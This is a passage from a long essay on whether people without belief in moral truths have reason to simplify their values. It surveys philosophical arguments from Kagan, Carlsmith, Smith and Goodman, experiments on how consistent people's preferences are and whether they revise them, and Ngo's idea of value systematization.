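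Zhao answers that ease of use is the wrong kind of reason for a moral belief. Someone who thinks it permissible to kill one person to save five cannot defend that belief by saying that the theory behind it is convenient. There is also no obvious way to decide how many of our judgements to give up for a given amount of convenience. Perhaps we should give up none, and use simplicity only to choose between theories that fit our judgements equally well.

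Simple theories may not even be convenient to use. People usually judge everyday cases easily, although philosophers struggle to find the rules behind their judgements. For example, most people think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others, but philosophers disagree about why. Utilitarianism has one short principle, to maximise well-being, but applying it can require predicting the consequences of every available act. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have therefore advised people to follow easier rules in daily life. This argument against simple theories is weaker for unfamiliar cases, where people may have no quick judgement to rely on.

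### Distinctions that nothing deeper explains

The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers a different reason to prefer values with few exceptions. He rejects "dangling distinctions", which we treat as morally important although no broader distinction explains why they matter. As Zhao reports, Kagan imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped. Discovering that this distinction underlies his intuitions does not justify it.

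In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) describes his book as an attack on two commonsense beliefs. The first is that there are limits to the sacrifices morality requires of us, and the second is that morality forbids certain acts even when they would promote the overall good. Many people support the second belief by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. Kagan argues that no deeper distinction explains this one and concludes that allowing harm is just as bad as doing it.

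Kagan may think that dangling distinctions make a theory less likely to be true. Zhao considers whether an anti-realist could instead reject them as unfair. If I blame Tom for breaking a promise to a friend, I should blame Jane equally for doing the same in similar circumstances. This idea of fairness would count against the Pisa man, who treats people differently because of their birthplace, but not against the Tuesday man, because he does not treat anyone else unfairly.

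Zhao replies that most people accept some dangling distinctions even when they notice that nothing deeper explains them. For example, they think that it matters whether someone is a friend or a stranger, and that a person who deliberately drowns someone is worse than one who lets someone drown out of cowardice. If we are surer of such judgments than of the general ban on dangling distinctions, we should weaken the ban. The example of the slaveholder does not show otherwise, since we can reject his principle out of concern for the person he would leave to suffer, without having any view about dangling distinctions.

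The ban also leads to a regress. If every distinction needed a deeper one to explain it, the deeper one would need another, and so on. Kagan accepts that justification must stop somewhere, and he stops at the distinction between maximising the good and failing to do so. But if he may leave that distinction unexplained, his opponents can ask why they may not do the same with two or three others.

He could answer that fewer unexplained distinctions are better than more. This avoids the regress because it asks us to reduce their number, not to eliminate them. But it is an appeal to simplicity, so an anti-realist cannot use it to show why simplicity matters. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* raises a similar problem by comparing Kagan with Brad Hooker, whose method is similar in many ways but gives intuitions a different role. Unless Kagan can give a compelling reason for the role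 he assigns them, he is assuming that his method is the right one.

Zhao allows that anti-realists may drop a distinction if they stop endorsing it when they see that nothing supports it. They may also revise their judgements where inconsistencies become a nuisance. He thinks this will lead to small repairs, not to theories that overturn much of ordinary morality. His position is therefore a form of conservatism about values, in which keeping the judgements anti-realists already have usually matters more than simplicity.

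### Wanting to be whole

A person might also like having unified values. Jonathan Bennett, who did not believe in moral truths, explained his search for general principles by "my wish to be whole and interconnected in my person". He wanted to understand some of his attitudes as parts or results of more general ones. He did not think the nature of morality required this of anyone.

Zhao objects that moral judgements concern other people too. If I call an act wrong, I imply that others have reason not to do it and that we may blame them if they do. It would be strange to blame people for refusing to kill one person to save five just because I like simple theories. Zhao compares this to insisting on seeing a film when the rest of the group wants to go to the park. He thinks we should look for an impartial solution when our preferences conflict with other people's in matters that affect everyone.

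This objection does not apply to values that Bennett uses only to guide his own life. He may prefer his commitments to form a whole, just as he might prefer a tidy house. But he then has no ground for criticising someone who prefers a less orderly life. The Tuesday man can reply that he does not want his commitments to form a whole, or that they already do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a better answer in two essays from 2023. He compared systematic ethics to drawing a curve through points on a graph. Statisticians often prefer a simple curve to one that bends to pass through every point, because the simple one usually predicts new data better. If there is no moral truth to predict, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the simple curve to just doing whatever seems best in each case.

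Carlsmith doubts that a liking for order can justify giving up values such as concern for others' suffering, because that liking is only one preference among many. He is also unconvinced by money-pump arguments, because the losses may be small compared with what people would have to give up to make their preferences coherent.

But he thinks logical consistency does not depend on what anyone likes. Suppose someone intends to blame people who let a nearby child drown to protect an expensive suit, and not to blame people who buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child. They also intend to blame both groups or neither. Nobody can carry out all three intentions, however little they care about consistency. This argument does not support simplicity, because a person can carry out a policy with forty exceptions.

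In the second essay, Carlsmith's own reason for examining our values is that it helps us understand which policies are possible and what we are in fact doing, so that we can choose what to be. He imagines someone eating pork who hears about a man keeping a dog in a cramped crate until slaughter. The diner is horrified, but then remembers that farmers keep pigs in similar conditions, and he feels little for the pigs. After thinking about other animals, he finds that his feelings follow a rule: he cares about the animals that his culture treats as important.

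That rule fits his reactions well, but once he sees it, he may not want to live by it. He can think again about what upset him in the dog's case. If he decides it was the suffering, he can stop eating pork even if he still feels little for pigs. On Carlsmith's view, such a choice helps determine what he values, so his values do not depend on his feelings alone.

The diner may end up with a simpler rule, but its simplicity would not be the reason for adopting it. Carlsmith denies that seeing ourselves clearly means simplifying ourselves. He does see one advantage in simple values. Someone who aims only at the greatest total well-being knows what they are working for, while someone who just says their values are complicated may not. But a simple description helps people understand themselves only if it is accurate, and Carlsmith thinks many utilitarians have a false picture of what they care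 about.

This is a good reason for anti-realists to examine their values, even if they have no preference for tidy theories. But examining their values does not guarantee that they will reject strange ones. The Tuesday man already knows his rule, and he could still choose to keep it after imagining next Tuesday's pain as vividly as possible.

A commenter on the first essay answered more briefly that anti-realists should do ethics because they might be wrong about anti-realism. Someone who thinks moral realism has a one-in-five chance of being true has some reason to care about Zhao's likelihood argument. How much they should revise their values depends on how they weigh being right, if there are moral truths, against giving up things they care about, if there are none.

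### Whether unified desires are more rational

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claimed that unity makes desires more rational. He held that when someone wants something for its own sake, we can criticise that desire if it is not suitably general, or does not belong to a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible. On this account, deliberation includes trying to fit each desire into a wider outlook and tending to discard those that do not fit.

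Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, objects that rationality does not require people to generalise their desires. In Hills's example, someone likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. If she generalised and decided that she loves dogs, she would also love Scottish terriers, which she has never met and might otherwise have disliked. Many people would do this, but Hills compares her with Europeans who had seen only white swans and would have been wrong to conclude that all swans were white.

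The comparison is not entirely convincing. Someone who had seen thousands of white swans should have expected the next one to be white, even though black swans existed. But a swan has a colour whatever anyone expects. The woman's experience of other dogs is evidence about whether she will enjoy the company of terriers. It is less clear what her other desires could be evidence of when she wonders whether to want terriers to flourish for their own sake, unless some things are worth wanting regardless of what she wants.

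Hills also argues that conflicting desires are not like contradictory beliefs. Someone with only $5 may want to give $5 to each of two charities. He cannot do both, but it would not be an improvement if he stopped wanting to help one of them. He can rank the two desires and act on the stronger, whereas two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

Smith says he was influenced by non-cognitivist accounts of moral judgement. When people reason about morality, they try to make their principles more general, coherent and unified. If moral judgements express desires, as many non-cognitivists believe, then these desires must be subject to the same rational pressure. Smith rejects non-cognitivism but thinks it is right about this. Zhao challenges the starting point, since he doubts that people who deny moral truths have good reason to unify their principles when doing so means giving up many of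 their judgements.

Smith has since given up the book's argument that all ideal reasoners would want the same things. The argument had to cover possible reasoners as well as actual ones, because even if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, people in another possible world might want only something else and be just as coherent. He still holds that some desires can be criticized for lacking unity, and thinks Parfit showed at most that not all desires can be.

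Even if unity makes desires more rational, it is an awkward standard to use against eccentrics. The Pisa man has a single final value, so by this standard he does better than most people, who care about their families, friends, music, justice and much else, and cannot derive all of these from one principle. Someone who was indifferent to everything would have simpler values still. To criticise the Pisa man for his exception without praising his narrowness, we would have to say which kinds of simplicity count.

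### Simplicity in another language

How simple a value is also depends on the words available to describe it. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" to show that a similar problem affects predictions. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue.

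Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a date, so "grue" seems more complicated. Let "bleen" mean blue if people first examine the thing before the date, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if people first examine the thing before the date, and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem more complicated to that speaker.

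The Tuesday man could speak a similar language, in which "nain" means pain on any day but Tuesday and "tain" means pain on a Tuesday. His rule would be "avoid nain". Ours would be "avoid nain and tain", which is longer and seems to join two unrelated things. If the shorter rule were the more rational one, he could make his values more rational by inventing a word.

Ordinary words can also make a theory look simpler than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "well-being", which may be one name for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and other things. A theory on which only well-being matters might then have several basic values rather than one. The same may be true of "friendship", if the relationships we call by that name have no single thing in common.

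Zhao's calculation also depends on the choice of language. It favoured the single principle because there were only twelve candidate features. Suppose we invent a feature for every possible pattern of right and wrong acts. One such feature might belong to all acts that injure someone or break a promise, but not to those that fail to return a kindness. With ten kinds of act, there would be 1,024 features instead of twelve. If they were all equally likely, a single principle would make our judgements no more probable than separate duties would. The argument therefore needs some way to exclude contrived features, just as Armstrong and Mindermann had to exclude contrived programming languages.

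Goodman himself proposed that we rely on words that people have often used successfully in past predictions. This test favours "green" over "grue", and "pain" over "nain". But applied to values, it favours whatever distinctions people are used to drawing. The slaveholder's neighbours had long used words for skin colour to decide how to treat people. Someone brought up to speak of nain could also defend his rule as the traditional one.

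David Lewis suggested instead that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really are alike. Pains resemble one another in how they feel, and a pain does not start to feel different at midnight. An anti-realist can accept this, since it concerns pain and not morality. But the Tuesday man can also agree that "pain" picks out a more natural group of experiences, and still ask why he should care only about natural groups. A realist who expects moral truths to concern natural properties has an answer, but an anti-realist needs some other reason.

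We might also call "pain" simpler for creatures like us, because we can tell that we are in pain without looking at a calendar. This difference between the two concepts would make "avoid pain" easier to learn and follow. But if it also made caring about pain more rational, it would count against many ordinary values. A father can't tell which child in a playground is his without knowing something about the past, and few people would think it more rational for him to care instead about whichever child laughs loudest.

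## Whether people make their preferences more consistent

Grace guessed that people who notice a conflict among their preferences often want to resolve it. Psychologists and economists have tested this in experiments since the 1960s. The most useful experiments show people a conflict in what they have said and done, and record what they change. Counting inconsistent choices or asking people whether they accept an axiom is not enough, because people may choose inconsistently but accept the axioms once they understand them, or agree to an axiom but keep the choices that violate it.

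### How consistent people's choices are

Economists can score a person's consistency without knowing what the person wants. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with members of 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue and a red account, and one account, chosen at random, then paid out. The exchange rate between the two accounts varied from round to round.

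Suppose that in one round a woman can have 100 blue tokens, 50 red ones or a mixture, and takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can have 50 blue, 100 red or a mixture, and takes 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round, 40 blue and 20 red would have used only 40/100 + 20/50 = 80% of her budget, so she seems to prefer 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round, 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 80% of her budget, so she seems to have the opposite preference. No utility function that always gives more tokens a higher value fits both choices. If her budgets had been just over 20% smaller, she could not have chosen the mixtures she turned down, and there would be no conflict. Her score is therefore 0.8, while a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

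The Dutch participants scored about 0.88 on average, but their scores varied widely. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth than others with similar incomes, education and families. The link hardly changed when Choi and colleagues also took account of past income, risk tolerance and personality. Careful people may both score well and look after their money, so this doesn't show that consistency makes people rich.

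A high score doesn't show that someone has chosen well. A man who always put all his tokens in the blue account would score 1, even though he could sometimes have had twice as many tokens in the red one. If both accounts were equally likely to pay out, he would be giving up money by always choosing blue.

Testing whether people's preferences form cycles is harder, because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He drew the chances as slices of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the size of the prize, and between the first and last gambles by the chance of winning.

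After a trial session with 18 students, Tversky picked eight who seemed likely to behave this way and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. Several of them usually took the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were far apart, so their most frequent choices formed a cycle. Because he selected the students this way, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

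Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, questioned whether the students' preferences were cyclic at all. Suppose someone's ranking of three gambles changes with her mood. From best to worst, she ranks them ABC, BCA and CAB, each a third of the time. Her preferences are never cyclic, yet she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

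A stricter test uses the fact that whenever a person with transitive preferences ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C. If P(A, B) is how often she chooses A over B, then

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

The woman with changing moods just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who made each of the three choices in the cycle 80% of the time would fail, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is more than 1. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence fitted transitive preferences that vary.

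This weakens the evidence for cyclic preferences but does not show that people's preferences are transitive. Someone who went round the cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction half the time would choose each gamble in a pair equally often, and so would easily pass the test. Even if each of a person's rankings is transitive, someone whose rankings keep changing would still be open to a money pump.

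### The Allais choices

The best-known violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented it at a conference in Paris in 1952. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. You first choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
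| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A because it guarantees a million, but then choose D because they will probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize. If we cover the last column, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. The covered tickets give the same result whichever option you choose within a pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

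Leonard Savage, whose own theory included a version of independence, chose A and D when Allais showed him a problem of this kind over lunch. He later arranged the outcomes by ticket, saw that only the first eleven tickets could make a difference, and switched from D to C. "I have corrected an error," he wrote in 1954. Allais thought Savage's original choices had not needed correcting. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) emphasises that Allais was arguing about how a rational man would choose, not only describing how people behave.

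Violations of independence also occur outside written choices about millions of dollars. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) gave humans and monkeys choices with matching payoffs and found that both species violated the axiom over a broad range of probabilities. Some of the human participants violated it in much the same way as the monkeys. But monkeys can't be asked to reconsider their choices, and Allais and Savage disagreed about what people would do on reflection.

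### Arguing with people about their choices

In one of the first studies of this question, published in 1968, the economist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives decisions designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. The executives tended to find transitivity compelling and to want to correct their violations of it. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) notes that early studies of this kind had small samples and weak or no incentives, and that the experimenter often guided the discussion. Executives who changed their answers may have been agreeing with an expert rather than convinced.

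In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published a fairer test. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical Allais-type choices. Those who violated the independence axiom then read an argument for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for choosing A and D. When everyone chose again, few people changed their minds, and violating the axiom was still the most common response. Those who still violated it after reading the argument in its favor were rejecting the axiom as it applied to those choices, since nobody had asked them to judge it as a general rule.

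Bayle and colleagues note that two larger experiments have since confirmed this result. In one, 147 people in Germany made choices for real money. At first, 60 of them violated independence, and 32 of these switched to obeying it after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading the argument against it. The number of people violating independence therefore went from 60 to 61.

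If the experimenters had presented only the argument for independence, about half of the people who violated the axiom would have seemed to be correcting a mistake. Presenting both arguments showed that many people could be persuaded in either direction. The argument for the axiom persuaded 53% of its readers, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument adopted his choices. The arguments also changed which violations people made. Before reading them, participants were about as likely to choose the equivalent of B and C as of A and D. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones, which neither argument supported.

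### Showing people their own inconsistencies

An experimenter can show people their conflicting answers side by side without giving any arguments. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 students at Cornell University, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw some investments twice, once as a lottery in several stages and once as a single lottery with the same final chances. If a student chose the riskier investment in one version and the safer one in the other, the researchers showed both answers on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

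The results are clearest for the 237 students who came back two to four weeks later for a second session. When their answers were inconsistent, they revised them 46.0% of the time. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between different versions of the same choice fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students did not become noticeably more or less cautious on average, so they were not all moving towards one attitude to risk.

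Benjamin and colleagues broke independence down into six simpler principles, and reconsidering made students more consistent with five of them. The exception was the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on things that could have happened but no longer can. Students violated it as often at the end as at the beginning. Their choices resemble Maurice's defence of his travel plans, since he too cared about an option he had turned down.

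In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which principles they wanted to follow. They presented six axioms as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants could let the rule make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Either decision could affect participants' earnings, so they had a financial reason not to endorse a rule they didn't like.

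On average, about 85% of the participants endorsed each axiom by letting it determine choices for them. They then chose between lotteries in 33 problems likely to produce violations. People who had endorsed an axiom were no more likely to obey it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The participants then saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of the 468 conflicts with the six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom. In 13% they gave up the axiom, and in 37% they kept both the axiom and their choices. In the remaining few, they gave up the axiom and also changed their choices, or made changes that left a conflict.

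When people resolved a conflict, then, they usually sided with the axiom. But the average conceals large differences between axioms:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

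The rule about irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks a lottery from a set of three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. Dominance requires choosing one lottery over another if it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. At the start, 90% of participants endorsed dominance, more than endorsed any other axiom, but it was the axiom they were least willing to change their choices to fit.

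People who kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it may have been tired. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise for a given axiom and 40% the last time, although this difference could be due to chance. They may also have treated the axiom as a good general rule with exceptions, much as someone can believe in keeping promises and break one to help a friend. Decision theorists usually require an axiom to hold in every case, so a person who allows exceptions has not accepted it in that sense.

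### Conviction or pressure

Participants may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this by asking students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider them. But a student who saw two different answers to what was clearly the same question could easily have guessed which response would look sensible, and a student guessing in this way would also have left consistent answers alone.

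Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should get C rather than A. If participants had endorsed rules just to please the experimenter, they should have endorsed these too, but only about 11% did. Among those who endorsed an opposite rule, violated it and then resolved the conflict, 36% changed their choices to fit the rule, compared with 79% for the real axioms.

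The check was less reassuring for independence when the experiment moved online, with 500 participants. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. They may have followed any rule they had endorsed, or may not have understood the two rules well enough to tell them apart.

The participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, with questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Below-average scorers changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave it up (36% versus 17%). Above-average scorers did the two about equally often (27% versus 30%). We would expect the opposite pattern if independence were a truth that people grasp by thinking harder, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

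When Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time, they found that people favoured the real axiom over its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about irrelevant alternatives. For some of the others there was little evidence either way, because few people had endorsed the opposite rule. They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had endorsed and violated the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for its opposite. The difference is real, but 21% is far below the 78% in the laboratory. At the start, 51% of these participants endorsed the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them weren't reading closely.

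Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones, such as independence, which involve mixing lotteries. The German experiment explained independence using the choices participants had just made, but overall they were no more consistent afterwards. This suggests that failure to recognise violations is not the only reason they persist. Some people seem to understand the axiom and reject it.

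Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that offering absurd rules alongside the axioms makes the axioms look better than they are. They left out the opposites and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, such as these two:

| | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
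|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Dominance therefore requires choosing the first. But anyone who chooses it and draws a ticket from 81 to 100 will get nothing and know they could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with a smaller version of this choice, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

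In the new experiment, 237 students in Bonn endorsed the axioms less often than the Ohio students had. Of the Bonn students, 83% endorsed dominance, 68% endorsed transitivity and 40% endorsed branch independence, which says that if two lotteries share an outcome, replacing it in both with some other outcome should not affect the choice between them. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the student ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the student ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. By this standard, about 70% of the clear cases were intentional.

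That figure is probably too high. Students had to click a button before they could change anything, so those who had not endorsed an axiom at the start and then violated it would count as intentional violators if they did nothing. Some of them may have thought hard about the axiom, but others may have wanted to finish a 90-minute session.

The results for transitivity are more compatible than they first appear. In Ohio, most violations were mistakes, while in Bonn significantly more were intentional. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets of lotteries used to test transitivity in Ohio, one option was plainly better than another, so anyone who violated the axiom had probably not been paying attention. The lotteries in Bonn gave people something to regret. People seem ready to correct a choice they can't explain, but often keep one they can give a reason for. When they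 do keep it, describing the outcomes in more detail might remove the inconsistency, as with Maurice.

### Consistency from an arbitrary start

People can also be consistent about values they picked up by accident. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these purchases were real. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered about $16.

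Over 95% of the students nevertheless offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated bottle of wine than for an ordinary one. So their prices made sense relative to one another, although the general level depended on an irrelevant number.

In another of their experiments, students listened to an unpleasant noise. One group said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and a second group said whether they would for 50 cents. All the students then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60, but students in both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. An economist who saw only one student's answers would have concluded that the student had a sensible, steady dislike of noise.

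Later researchers have often found weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect. Arbitrary numbers may influence people most when they have little idea what something is worth to them, as with a strange noise.

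Even a small effect of this kind matters for interpreting tests of consistency. A student who settles on a price because of two random digits can apply it to every later choice and get a perfect score, even though all her prices are too high.

### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Choosing may change what people value. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two appliances to keep, and then asked for new ratings. On average, they rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before, and the one they had turned down lower. Many psychologists concluded that people adjust their preferences to fit their choices, perhaps because it is uncomfortable to have given up something good. If so, people's preferences become more consistent over time because they come to favour whatever they happened to choose.

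Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same pattern would appear if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each. Ratings are imprecise, so her true liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the one she really likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. The appliance she takes is a 4 only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average true value is

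¼ × 4 + ¾ × 6 = 5.5.

By the same reasoning, the appliance she rejects has an average true value of 4.5. If her second ratings are correct on average, they will differ by an average of one point between appliances she first rated equally, even though her tastes haven't changed, because her choice reflects differences that her first ratings missed.

To show that this happens in practice, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. From the first rating to the second, the items they later chose still rose compared with those they later rejected. Since the choice came after both ratings, it couldn't have caused the change.

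Later experiments removed the problem in two ways. Some measured how much more the ratings changed when people chose between the two rounds of rating than when they chose after both. Others used choices that could not reveal any preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see. In fact the screen had shown no destinations, and the experimenters decided afterwards which one each person had "chosen". People then rated that destination higher than before, but not when a computer had made the choice for them.

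In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the selection problem Chen and Risen had identified. Choosing still changed people's ratings by about 0.4 of a standard deviation on average. So choosing does change preferences, although part of what Brehm measured was probably selection.

These experiments mostly use options that people like about equally, and an effect of this size wouldn't make anyone enjoy a topping they hate. But it could help someone like Yudkowsky, who has to break a cycle in his preferences among pizza toppings and has no reason to favour any particular ordering. If he picks onions, he may come to like them a little more than the alternatives, and his new ordering will then seem to have been right all along, even though he could have ended up just as content with pineapple.

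## Whether people make their values simpler

Yudkowsky could break the cycle in his pizza preferences without making his tastes simpler, but in ethics, people often change their views far more than consistency requires. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy, wondered why so many people accept moral systems that don't fit all their existing values. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, utilitarians give everyone's interests equal weight, and egoists count only their own interests. Dai found that each theory explained many, but not all, of his moral intuitions. Yet people who adopt such a theory often seem to lose the intuitions that contradict it, or at least to feel them less strongly.

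Dai suggested that people use a shortcut for correcting errors. If many related intuitions follow a pattern and a few do not, people assume that the few are mistakes and replace them with what the pattern implies. This works well for judging size. People's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger roughly follow area, so someone who learns to calculate area has good reason to give up the few guesses that disagree with it. Whether the shortcut is as reliable in ethics depends on whether there are moral truths for intuitions to get wrong, but people may use it there either way.

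If people do make their values simpler, those who start with the same intuitions could end up with different theories. Suppose Ruth and Peter share ten intuitions, each about whether a certain act is right or wrong. Theory A contradicts the first two and theory B contradicts the next two, so each theory fits eight of the ten. Each person will accept the first theory they meet that fits at least seven. Ruth meets A first and accepts it, and her first two intuitions change to match. When she later meets B, it contradicts four of her intuitions and fits only six, so she rejects it. Peter meets B first and rejects A for the same reason. They now disagree about four of the ten acts, although each has a simple theory that fits all their intuitions.

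Dai thought this might help explain why some of the people he argued with were utilitarians and others egoists, though they may also have started with different intuitions. So he didn't want to adopt a moral system that might permanently change his intuitions until he understood why the same method led people to such different conclusions. One of his readers doubted that people discard the intuitions, and thought they more often reclassify them. For example, a new utilitarian may still object to lying, but because lies tend to make people unhappy.

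### Value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this kind of change "value systematization" and defines it as learning to see one's earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones (*Value systematization*, 2023). He compares it to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. People who systematize their values have to balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism, much as scientists have to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

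A simple formula shows how this balance could work, though Ngo doesn't give one. Let the score of a set of values be the number of rules it needs, plus an amount w for every judgement it overturns, where a lower score is better. Suppose someone has ten separate rules and finds a principle that agrees with eight of them.

| What they do | Rules | Judgements overturned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ten separate rules | 10 | 0 | 10 |
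| Adopt the principle with two exceptions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Adopt the principle without exceptions | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2w |

Even someone who refuses to overturn any judgement gains by finding the principle, because three rules (the principle and its two exceptions) replace ten. A person will give up the exceptions only if w is less than 1, which means they would rather overturn a judgement than add a rule.

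Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. He thinks utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people and then come to care mainly about welfare. Their theory answers many questions that ordinary moral views leave open, but it has implications that most people find hard to accept. Ngo concludes that it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. In his milder examples, people keep more of what they valued before. Someone may extend their concern for friends and family to a much wider circle, or become an environmentalist and so unite their worries about different kinds of damage to nature.

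People rarely try to systematize their taste in food. Someone who likes olives, mangoes and burnt toast doesn't usually look for a principle that connects them, let alone try to enjoy other foods that fit it. Ngo thinks people feel the urge to systematize most strongly in morality, and warns against assuming that it is as strong elsewhere. The urge may be stronger in morality partly because people have to justify their moral judgements to each other, but not their taste in food.

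Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Someone who cares about doing good in general may come to care mainly about one cause, and someone who values friendship may come to care mainly about a few friends. Broadening and narrowing can work together. If nine of a person's ten values turn out to be special cases of one broader value, the tenth makes up half of what remains, so dropping it would make their values much simpler. But the theory doesn't predict whether someone's values will become broader or narrower unless we can measure simplicity and conservatism independently.

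A commenter on Ngo's post asked why anyone would systematize their values. If someone values three things for their own sake and discovers a broader value that covers them, the commenter argued, they have no reason to care about the broader value instead. They might use it to make quick decisions, but they would still check the results against the three things they cared about. A person who loves Alice and Bob may try to improve the economy to help them, but need not start to value the economy for its own sake. The commenter thought people do sometimes make this switch, because they forget which of their values were only means to others.

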